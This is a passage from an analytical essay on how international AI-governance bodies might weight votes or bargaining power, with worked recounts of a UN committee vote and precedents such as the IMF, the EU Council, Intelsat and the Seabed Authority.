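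Host-state figures are the easiest to estimate, but they are still rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of their combined performance, China about 15 per cent, the EU around 5 per cent and all other countries together about 5 per cent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and owners have added a great many chips since. The American lead is far too large to be an artefact of these gaps, but the data are too rough for allocating votes to the nearest percentage point. By comparison, the two estimates of the US population differ by 2 per cent.

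The unit for measuring compute is also open to dispute. Drafters could count chips, electrical power, or calculations per second, and a country with many older chips would do better on the first two than on the third. China would have a strong interest in that choice.

Tying votes to compute also rewards building more of it. If the world has 100 units of compute, a state with 5 units that builds 5 more goes from 5 per cent of the votes to 9.5 per cent (10 out of 105). A state with 75 units that builds 5 more goes only from 75 to 76.2 per cent. The incentive is therefore strongest for states trying to catch up, and they would have to keep building just to hold their share while others expanded. This seems a perverse incentive for a body that might want to slow down frontier AI.

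Freezing the shares on a fixed date would remove the incentive, but it would also write today's ranking into the treaty, which is close to the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about in September. A milder remedy would be to base members' dues on the same declared compute as their votes. A government that exaggerated its capacity would then owe higher dues, though a rich one might think the votes worth the money.

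### Recounting the November vote

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved Russia's draft in late November by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42, but the difference does not affect the result.

The draft dealt with the UN's two new AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly had approved the panel's members in February over strong American objections. The November text had 13 points, which affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI and reviewed the two bodies' first year. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил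 российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) also lists technology transfer, linguistic diversity, digital sovereignty and the gap between rich and poor countries in digital technology. None of these accounts mentions a limit on frontier models.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It may have meant open-source software, since RAPSI reports complaints during the talks that the text gave such software too much attention. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process's substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

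Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different account. He said that his delegation had removed the most contentious passages, and that some states opposed the priority for developing countries and the concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. In Kommersant he accused Western governments of using the no vote to put off important decisions. Both accounts could be partly true. Zambia abstained because no one had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue.

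Press reports identify the positions of only 48 of the 136 states that voted yes or no, so the recount is limited to those. The yes side consists of Russia, its four co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua), Mexico, and the six supporters that Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) names: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar. EconoTimes reports that Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway voted no. The recount also assumes that the United States, the United Kingdom and all 27 EU states voted no, because their statements imply it.

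| Basis for votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes (all 136 states) | 79 | 57 | Passes |
| Population (48 states) | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion | Passes |
| Square root of population (48 states) | 152,000 | 152,000 | Level |
| Compute by host state, early 2025 (48 states) | 15 to 20% of world total | about 80% or more | Fails |
| Money owed to the UN budget (48 states) | about 27% of total | about 61% | Fails |

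The missing states cannot change the population result, because only 21 of them voted no. Even if those were the 21 most populous of the missing states, starting with Indonesia and Pakistan, they would add about 2.2 billion people, bringing the total population of the states against to 3.3 billion. The draft would still pass by a simple majority of the votes cast.

If votes were weighted by compute or by budget contributions, the other states could not save the draft either. The United States alone would defeat it on compute as long as it hosts more than half of the world's total, so the gaps in the 2025 dataset hardly matter. The known opponents already owe more than half of the budget, which would defeat the draft if votes followed contributions.

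The missing votes would decide only the square-root result. That result is level without them because the EU's 27 members each add their own square root, and together these roughly offset the size of India and China. Of the missing states, 67 voted yes and 21 voted no, so the draft would probably pass once their votes are counted.

Population weighting leaves the result unchanged but makes it depend far more on India and China, which supply almost four fifths of the people on the yes side. Among the 48 states, the draft would fail if either of them switched to no. With equal votes, one switch would only have changed the count to 78 to 58. Missed votes would also matter more under population weighting. According to a note in United Nations records of the committee's 2025 votes, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia told the UN afterwards that they had meant to vote for a text. If India missed a vote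 weighted by population, almost 18 per cent of the world's votes would be missing.

Weighting votes by population and by compute also gives different results for a vote with quite different alliances. In 2025 the United States opposed a UN resolution on the military use of AI, having supported a similar one the year before. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the other no votes came from Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. These five states have about 540 million people, or 6.5 per cent of the world's population, so they would also have lost heavily if votes were weighted by population. If votes were weighted by compute, the United States could have stopped the resolution by itself.

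Recounts like these assume that delegations would behave the same way under any voting rule, which is unrealistic. A Russian diplomat who needed American votes would have written a different text, and delegations may take more care over a binding decision than over a recommendation. The figures show which governments a drafter would have to win over under each rule, but they are much weaker evidence of what those governments would agree to.

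### Requiring several majorities

Drafters who don't trust any one count alone can require a majority on more than one. A *double majority* of states and population prevents many small states from overruling most of the world's people, or a few populous states from overruling most states. The EU uses a modified form of this rule. The November draft would have met a simple version, with 79 states to 57 and a clear lead on population.

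Richard Hudson, an American peace campaigner, proposed a plan he called the Binding Triad. Each delegation in the General Assembly would still cast one vote, but the UN would count it in three ways. A resolution would need support from two thirds of the members voting, from members with two thirds of the world's population, and from members that contribute two thirds of the UN's regular budget. Most resolutions that met all three thresholds would become binding, but Hudson excluded the use of military force and matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

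No state could block a resolution alone, since the largest shares are India's 18 per cent of the population and the United States' 22 per cent of the budget. Some pairs could, because India and China together have just over a third of the world's people, and China and the United States together owe 42 per cent of the budget. On the count of states, any 65 members could block if everyone voted, and the 65 smallest together have less than 1 per cent of the world's population. The plan would therefore replace the five vetoes in the Security Council with a large number of possible blocking groups.

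Russia's draft would have failed because it had 58 per cent of the yes and no votes, short of two thirds, and its known opponents owe 61 per cent of the budget. That might reassure the governments that lost in November. It also shows that a divided Assembly would rarely produce binding rules, because a large surplus on one count cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg preferred to average the counts. In *Transforming the United Nations System* (2013) he proposed the formula

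*W* = (*P* + *C* + *M*) / 3

where *P* is a member's share of world population, *C* its share of contributions and *M* its share of the membership, which is 1/193 for everyone. China would have about 12.5 per cent of the votes, the United States 9 per cent, India 6.5 per cent and Tuvalu 0.17 per cent. A surplus on one count can now make up for a shortfall on another. For the November draft, putting the full tally of states together with the known figures for population and money gives about 37 per cent in favour and 35 per cent against, with the rest unknown or abstaining. The draft might have scraped through by simple majority, although it would have failed the Binding Triad on two counts out of three.

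Compute could be added to either design. In Schwartzberg's average, the United States, with three quarters of the world's compute, would gain many votes but would not control the result. If compute were instead one of the three counts in a triad, with a two-thirds threshold, nothing could pass without the United States, while China, with about 15 per cent, could not block a proposal on that count without partners. Given that imbalance, China would have little reason to join.

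## What do weights do when no state can be outvoted?

China could refuse to join a body whose rules gave the United States an effective veto, and the United States could refuse to join one that counted votes by population. Because treaties need consent, governments have to bargain over the terms before any voting rule binds them. Economists also use weights to analyse bargaining, but bargaining weights affect only part of the result.

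### Dividing the surplus

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two parties that can both gain from an agreement. Each has a fallback, and the rule selects the agreement with the largest product of the two gains over those fallbacks. The *weighted Nash solution* raises each gain to the power of that party's weight before multiplying:

(*x* − *d*)ʷ × (*y* − *e*)¹⁻ʷ

Here *x* and *y* are what the two parties receive, *d* and *e* are their fallbacks, and *w* is the first party's weight, between 0 and 1.

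Suppose an AI agreement between the United States and India would be worth $100 billion a year, to divide between them. Without it, the United States would have $50 billion and India $10 billion. These figures are invented, and the gap between the fallbacks represents the American lead in compute. The agreement creates a surplus of $40 billion over the combined fallbacks. Since *y* is 100 − *x*, the product becomes (*x* − 50)ʷ × (90 − *x*)¹⁻ʷ, which is largest when *x* = 50 + 40*w*. Each state therefore gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus equal to its weight.

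| Basis for weights | Weights (US, India) | United States gets | India gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50, 0.50 | 70 | 30 |
| Population | 0.19, 0.81 | 58 | 42 |
| Square root of population | 0.33, 0.67 | 63 | 37 |
| Compute on the state's territory | over 0.95, under 0.05 | over 88 | under 12 |

The United States would keep its 50 even with a weight of zero. Weights affect only how the surplus is divided, so a state far ahead in compute keeps most of its advantage whatever the weights are.

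Population weights give every person in both countries the same gain from the agreement, about $22 a year. But when each country's fallback (what it would get without an agreement) is included, the totals are about $165 per American and $29 per Indian. Equal totals per person would leave the United States with $19 billion, much less than its fallback.

Population weights also have the awkward side effect of giving a party with a small share of the surplus more reason to improve its fallback, because it depends more on that fallback. If the United States raised its fallback by 10 before the talks, for instance by building more data centres, it would end up 5 better off under equal weights and about 8 better off under population weights. If the two fallbacks together exceeded 100, there would be no surplus and no weights could produce an agreement.

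An AI treaty would be harder to divide than money, because a lower risk of disaster benefits both states and neither can transfer its share to the other. They would bargain instead over who may keep training AI systems, whose data centres inspectors visit, and who gets access to chips and models.

### What a population weight could mean

In much of the theory, the weights describe bargaining strength. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) treats them this way, and *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020), which concerns patent licences, adds that tactics can change a party's weight without changing its fallback. A conference can't allocate such weights. It could adopt a voting rule that counts India's 1.5 billion people, but that would not make India's negotiators more patient or skilful.

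A population weight could still serve as a standard of fairness. Someone who thinks that everyone should gain equally could criticize an actual agreement for falling short of the 58–42 split. But this standard takes the fallbacks as given, and a critic might reasonably ask why an early lead in chips should count as an entitlement.

A mediator could also use population weights to draft a proposal. The United States would prefer a draft that gave it 58 to its fallback of 50, but would reject it if it expected 70 from direct talks. The mediator can therefore apply its own weights only if the parties have agreed not to return to direct talks or have no hope of a deal without help. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies a language model as a neutral mediator that talks to each side in confidence and then proposes a replacement deal. The deal takes effect only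 if both sides accept, so neither has to accept less than it could already get.

The most practical use of weights is probably as a formula for sharing benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals, several of which would confine the development of the most powerful models to a joint international laboratory. Members could share the laboratory's income, or access to its models, by population without giving anyone an extra vote. This would avoid the fight over control, though the states with the best alternatives to an agreement would still have to accept the formula.

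There is also a theoretical argument for population weights. Nash's original rule requires that parties in identical positions get the same. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped that requirement and kept Nash's others. He showed that the remaining solutions are exactly those that result when groups of identical players bargain under the symmetric rule.

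India has roughly four times as many people as the United States, so imagine one American player and four identical Indian players. All five must agree, and all have equal weight. Each Indian player judges a deal by what India receives, so the product of the five gains is

(*x* − 50) × (*y* − 10) × (*y* − 10) × (*y* − 10) × (*y* − 10) = (*x* − 50)(*y* − 10)⁴

It is largest at 58 and 42, the same split as under population weights. A weight of four is therefore equivalent to four equal players with the same interests. If every person were a player, the weights would be exactly proportional to population.

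This makes the idea of one person, one bargainer precise, but the conditions are demanding. The players on each side must want the same thing, and Indians disagree about AI as much as anyone else. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* argues that Kalai's notion of replication restricts the players so much that it suits only a state-controlled economy. Each player must also be able to refuse the deal, but in real talks India has a single delegation that can refuse only once. By the same logic, a state would gain by splitting into several parties and lose by merging with another, and it would be odd for its people to get more or less for that reason.

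### Staying out while others join

When only two states are bargaining, either can prevent an agreement by refusing. With many states, the rest can go ahead without one that refuses, and its fallback then includes whatever it gains from their restraint. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied pollution treaties, assuming that no outside authority can enforce them. A state therefore joins and stays only while it does better inside the treaty than outside.

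The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *The economics of international agreements* (1995) works through an example with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution a country cuts benefits all ten equally, but that country bears the cost, which rises steeply as it cuts more. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
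|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A member of a four-country treaty earns 5,600 but would earn 6,200 as an outsider if it left the other three, so it leaves. A member of a three-country treaty earns 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, and FAO assumes that it stays. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

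Different weights inside the treaty would not keep four members from leaving. Each would need at least 6,200 to stay, or 24,800 in all, but together they earn only 22,400. Three members together earn 13,800 and need exactly that to stay, so there is no surplus for weights to divide.

Countries that deal with each other year after year could threaten to stop cutting pollution permanently if any of them defects. In this example, the threat would keep all ten in as long as they value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But carrying it out would hurt the punishers, so they would be tempted to forgive the defector and resume cooperating. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, considers only threats that the punishers would want to carry out. He finds that around 200 countries can then sustain full cooperation only if the total gains are small.

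A simplified version of his model shows why. Suppose a state that restrains itself loses 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 4. Two such states would each have a net loss of 2, but three would each have a net gain of 2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop as well, so it stays. A fourth state would gain 6 by joining but 12 by staying out, so it never joins. Now suppose the benefit is only 0.06. States then gain from restraint only if at least 167 take part, so a treaty of that size can hold together. But if all 200 states cooperated, each would gain only 2, compared with 790 when the benefit was 4.

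Later research has weakened this result in some cases. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review three decades of this research in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, including work on transfers between members, punishments and minimum numbers of ratifications. In their own model, a charge for leaving can make a larger treaty stable. They also cite work in which countries can reach an effective agreement once they can discuss what would happen if they reopened the talks.

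### From pollution to frontier AI

A treaty with two or three members could cover most of the world's large AI training runs, because the United States and China host most of the compute. A climate treaty that small would do little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accordingly starts with an executive council of those two states. Barrett's limit on numbers therefore matters less for frontier AI, at least for now. Scholefield and colleagues note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model. As more states become able to host dangerous training runs, an AI treaty will need more members, as pollution treaties do.

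Members of an AI treaty may also be able to withhold something valuable from outsiders. Barrett partly credits restrictions on trade with non-members for the nearly universal membership of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so a treaty could reserve them for members. That would put pressure on most states to join, but very little on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

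In other ways, frontier AI is harder to govern by treaty than pollution. Outsiders benefit from the members' restraint in both cases, but an outsider that keeps training AI while the members stop may also take the lead. One more polluter makes the climate slightly worse, whereas a single developer that lost control of a powerful system could harm everyone. A large membership would be poor evidence that an AI treaty was succeeding. Grabisch and colleagues report that when countries differ, the large stable treaties consist mostly of countries that contribute little. The AI equivalent would be a limit on training runs signed by 150 governments with no such runs in their countries.

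A state that races also faces the risk itself, which weakens its reason to stay out. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. They assume racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing.

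The modellers chose the 15 per cent figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The model's more useful result is that a joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. A promise to share the gains from AI according to population might therefore help to prevent a race, because the loser would be less badly off. But the loser would have to trust the winner to keep a promise that nobody could enforce.

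*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about two firms, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its models while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's models get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the stable outcome. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint can be stable, and when the risk is high, only restraint is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models for a time.

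In this model, restraint means that the leader pauses while the firm behind continues at full speed until it catches up. This bears on Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping, because such a pause would reduce the leader's advantage, whereas a uniform freeze would preserve it. A government that is ahead would presumably want the freeze.

All of this depends on what governments believe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they thought nuclear war an unacceptable risk, and assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would view it similarly. Its evidence, a 2023 statement signed by leading figures in AI, is weak support for a claim about governments, especially after the US government rejected global regulation in November.

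### Simulated negotiations

Researchers have also tried letting AI agents bargain on behalf of countries. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced the best-known example, RICE-N, a climate model that builds on an older economic model of the climate by William Nordhaus. In RICE-N, a program that learns by trial and error controls each region. The official version had 27 agents, according to *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023), which adapted it to trade groups.

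*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version, compares two ways of negotiating. In the first, each region offers every other region a deal, promising a cut in its own emissions and requesting one in return. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the other region accepts or rejects, and each region must then make the largest cut in any deal it has accepted. The second imitates a climate club, with border charges on imports. Compared with no negotiation, both methods substantially reduced warming, slightly lowered production and spread the costs more evenly. The survey warns that a uniform border charge could act as a carbon tax on developing regions. Population affects how a region values its own results, but it gives no region more say over the others.

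Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, used four identical agents to test what happens when a state breaks its word. The simulation covers 2016 to 2085, with three runs for each version. The score combines climate damage and the cost of policy, so it is always negative, and a score closer to zero is better. If all four agents made the same effort every year, their combined score would be −87.1.

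When agreements carried no penalty, the agents did worse than that, scoring between −89.5 and −88.2. With a small penalty for breaking an agreement, scores rose to between −85.9 and −85.1, although the agents still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty gave similar scores with no violations. With a large penalty, the agents avoided ambitious promises, and in the worst run the score fell back to −88.5. States may likewise respond to tough enforcement by promising less, but three runs with identical agents can only illustrate the mechanism. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences in bargaining power.

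Real negotiations often proceed through a series of small deals. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns position papers from a climate negotiation exercise into games in which pairs of players make commitments that they can't later withdraw. Each player looks after its own interests and knows what the others want. No bargaining method did best in every type of game. The paper scores each method by adding up the players' gains, which counts every player equally, however many people it might represent.

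None of these climate studies varied the parties' weights, so they provide no evidence on whether population weighting would change an agreement. RICE-N could be adapted to test this. A simulated mediator could propose deals under equal, population and compute weights, and the agents could accept or refuse them. The fallbacks would stay the same under all three weightings.

Newer simulations use language models as negotiators. *TradeWar* (2026) has them bargain over trade, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has them play games used to study international conflict. Neither paper presents its results as a forecast of what states would do. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites research in which language models gave way on trades where a person would have held out, which is a reason for caution in using them to study fallbacks. If a simulated United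 States conceded too easily, the real country's fallback would look less important than it is.

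## What has weighted voting done in existing organisations?

Governments have accepted weighted votes in dozens of organisations where they had real money or security at stake. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recorded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45 per cent used majority voting with equal votes, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent used weighted votes, according to a summary of the data in *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The data cover only the usual rule in each organisation's main body, so they don't show how often governments mix rules.

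The choice between majority and unanimity depends heavily on size. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an ordinary organisation with five founding members has about an even chance of adopting unanimity. With more than 40, the chance of unanimity is close to zero and the chance of majority voting is above 90 per cent. Security organisations are much more likely to choose unanimity than others of the same size. NATO's consensus rule, for example, let Turkey block the alliance's planning for Libya in 2011.

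Weighted voting is most common in development banks and in commodity organisations, which regulate trade in a product such as coffee. A bank or fund is 76 percentage points more likely to use it, and a commodity organisation is 30 points more likely. Both kinds of organisation are of little use without particular members, who know how much they are needed. A body that limited compute would resemble a commodity organisation, because it would fail without the few states that have most of the chips. But it would also resemble a security organisation, where governments usually want a veto, so it isn't clear from the dataset which voting system an AI body would choose.

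*Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring dispute in which rich states demand more votes because they pay more, while poor states appeal to sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing. Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and fewer new organisations have adopted it since.

### The IMF: votes for money

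Each member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of the IMF's accounting currency in its financial subscription, or "quota". The formula that guides the size of quotas gives a weight of 50 per cent to the size of the member's economy, 30 per cent to its openness, 15 per cent to how much its foreign income and capital flows vary, and 5 per cent to its reserves. The founders tied votes to money so that the countries supplying most of the funds would control the lending.

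Most decisions of the Board of Governors need a simple majority, but a change in subscriptions, and therefore in votes, needs 85 per cent. The United States, with 16.49 per cent of the votes, is the only member that can block such a change alone. Brazil, China, India and Russia together have only 13.5 per cent.

Petróczy calculated how the threshold changes members' power on the Banzhaf index, which counts how often each member's vote is decisive.

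| Member | Share of votes | Share of power at a 50% threshold | Share of power at an 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Malawi | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

At a threshold of 85 per cent, the American share of power falls to the same level as Japan's. Very few coalitions can reach this threshold, and most of those that do have hardly any votes to spare. The United States is decisive in all of them, Japan and China in nearly all, and India in about 94 per cent, so the index gives these members almost equal scores. Only the United States has a veto, while the others need partners to block a decision, and the index doesn't capture this important practical difference.

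The US veto has slowed reform at the IMF. In December 2010, the governors approved a shift of votes towards large emerging economies, but it did not take effect until January 2016 because the US Congress withheld its consent. In the meantime, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to set up a development bank, and China led the creation of another. China still has slightly fewer IMF votes than Japan, whose economy is less than a quarter the size of China's. A threshold that protects the original distribution of votes can make that distribution very hard to update, which would be a serious problem for an AI body if shares of compute changed quickly.

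There is also evidence that voting weights affect who receives an organisation's money. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026) compares organisations where contributions bring votes with more equal ones such as the UN. It found that large economies were able to steer resources towards preferred partners in the first group, but found no such pattern in the second. A World Inequality Lab summary (2026) adds that countries with cheaper access to influence also contribute less relative to their income. The voting rule may not be the whole explanation, because a lender has more to hand out than a body that mostly passes resolutions. An AI body that allocated chips or granted exemptions from a training limit would be more like a lender.

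### The EU Council: votes for people

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, is the main working example of population weights. A proposal from the European Commission passes if at least 55 per cent of the states, currently 15 of 27, support it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Decisions on tax and most foreign and security policy require unanimity.

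This double majority, which began to apply in 2014, replaced a system of negotiated weights that gave Germany the same number of votes as France despite Germany having about 20 million more people. Poland argued instead for weights based on the square root of population but failed to persuade the other member states.

Germany, France and Italy have 47 per cent of the EU's population, which would be enough for them to block any proposal on the population count. To prevent this, the treaty requires a blocking minority to include at least four states. This rule rarely matters. Kovács and colleagues cite a calculation that only 19 of the possible groups of three states would be populous enough to block a proposal if the rule didn't exist.

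They also calculate each member's power on both standard indices.

| Member | Share of EU population | Banzhaf share of power | Shapley–Shubik share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.8% | 12.2% | 18.1% |
| France | 15.2% | 10.1% | 13.6% |
| Poland | 8.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Hungary | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 1.74% | 0.83% |

The requirement for 15 states benefits small states because each of them counts as much as Germany towards it. Malta's share of power is about 14 times its share of the population on the Banzhaf index and about seven times on the Shapley–Shubik index. Germany's share of power is much smaller than its share of the population on the Banzhaf index, but almost exactly proportional on the Shapley–Shubik index.

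Medium-sized states lost power in the 2014 reform, especially those with shrinking populations, according to research that Kovács and colleagues review. Large states then gained power when the United Kingdom left. Admitting six Western Balkan countries would raise the number of states needed to pass a proposal from 15 to 19 but add only 3.9 per cent to the population, so the smallest current members would gain power and the largest would lose it. The smallest members' gain would be another case of the paradox of new members. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every current member would have less power than it has now.

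The Council's decisions bind the governments that lose, and the EU has a court to enforce them, but some governments have still defied them. In September 2015 the Council voted to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, against the votes of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took in nobody under the scheme and the Czech Republic took in 12 people. Poland had voted in favour, but it also took in nobody after a change of government. The EU's top court ruled in 2020 that all three had broken the law, but the scheme had already expired. An AI body without a comparable court should therefore expect worse compliance when a vote affects what a government regards as its security.

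### Intelsat: votes for use

Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, weighted votes by each member's use of the system. The United States was far enough ahead technically to have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it shared control because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The United States also needed other countries to build or accept ground stations. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology. American officials kept the talks out of the UN, where they expected developing countries to insist on equal votes.

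The interim agreement of 1964 initially estimated use from telephone traffic, including long domestic calls, which helped the United States because of places such as Hawaii. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original shares: 61 per cent for the United States, 8.4 for the United Kingdom, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, and less for everyone else.

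A simple majority would have let the United States decide everything, so on 14 important subjects the agreement required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. In practice, a proposal needed the support of the United States and of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had brought into the talks as a counterweight to Europe, had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some European support was also necessary.

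If the members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement dropped from 12.5 to 8.5 for certain decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5. The European members, with 30.5 per cent of the votes, could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days but could not stop them if the other four members agreed. On the rest of the 14 subjects, such as the charges for using satellites, the European members could block decisions indefinitely if they voted together.

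When more countries joined, each existing member's share shrank in proportion, but the figures of 12.5 and 8.5 stayed the same. Canada, Australia and Japan together then fell just short of 8.5, so the United States needed another partner. The agreement also limited newcomers to 17 per cent in total, which kept the American share above half.

Intelsat developed quickly. Its founders signed an agreement two years after the American law that authorised the project, and the first satellite went up eight months later. By 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent. Voting rules explain only part of this speed, because the founders were also few, mostly allies, and keen to start.

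The other governments had accepted American dominance of Intelsat on the condition that everyone would renegotiate the arrangement. The permanent agreement (Intelsat, 1971) capped any one governor's votes at 40 per cent and divided the excess equally among the rest. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could keep a proposal below two thirds, but the other governors could still pass it unless at least three of them sided with the United States. Each member also had one vote in an assembly of governments.

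The United States gave up a guaranteed majority because, according to Forethought, it cared most about the early decisions, above all the type of satellite. That bargain would be harder to repeat for frontier AI if the leading state expected its lead to grow, because it would have little reason to promise to give up votes that it expected to become more valuable.

### The Seabed Authority and ITER

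The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Its 36-member Council protects important states without giving any of them extra votes. Four large consumers of the relevant minerals form one chamber, four major investors in seabed mining form another, and four mineral exporters form a third. The developing states that hold most of the other seats form a fourth. If the Council fails to reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three of the four investors could therefore stop a proposal that the other 33 members supported. Rules for sharing the proceeds of mining require consensus.

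Forethought's overview, a self-described rough research note, tentatively suggests that the Authority lost the United States as a member by refusing to adopt weighted voting. The history gives this claim only limited support. President Reagan rejected the original 1982 treaty partly because of its voting rules, but he also objected to compulsory transfers of technology and limits on production. A 1994 agreement, which President Clinton's administration signed, met most of these objections. It introduced the chambers and reserved a Council seat for the state with the largest economy, if that state wanted one.

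The main obstacle since then has been the US Senate, which must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators declared their opposition, enough to defeat the treaty. Their complaints were mainly about sovereignty and royalties paid to an international body. Weighted votes might have won over a few of them, but an administration had already accepted the voting rules. An AI treaty would also have to satisfy both the administration and two thirds of the Senate.

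The Authority has also been slow. By July 2025, three decades after its creation, the Council had not agreed on rules for commercial mining. That April, President Trump had ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The chambers are only one possible cause of the delay, since many governments want a pause on mining.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Members' votes are weighted by their contributions, so the EU has about 45 per cent and the others about 9 per cent each. But the EU's large share gives it little advantage on the most important decisions, because the members must agree unanimously on the budget, the director-general, changes to cost shares, new members and amendments. They also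 had to adopt the voting weights unanimously.

This probably made it easier for rivals to join, and Russia stayed a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It has not guaranteed that members pay on time. In December 2007, the US Congress cut almost all of the American contribution for the following year. The reactor was due to start up in 2016, but under a plan its managers announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034. Faulty components and the pandemic account for part of the delay, so the case is weak evidence against unanimity.

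### The Montreal Protocol and entry into force

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest precedent for limiting AI training. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on a listed ozone-damaging chemical, and the new limit binds every party without further ratification. Under the original text, if the parties could not reach consensus, a tighter limit needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the chemicals.

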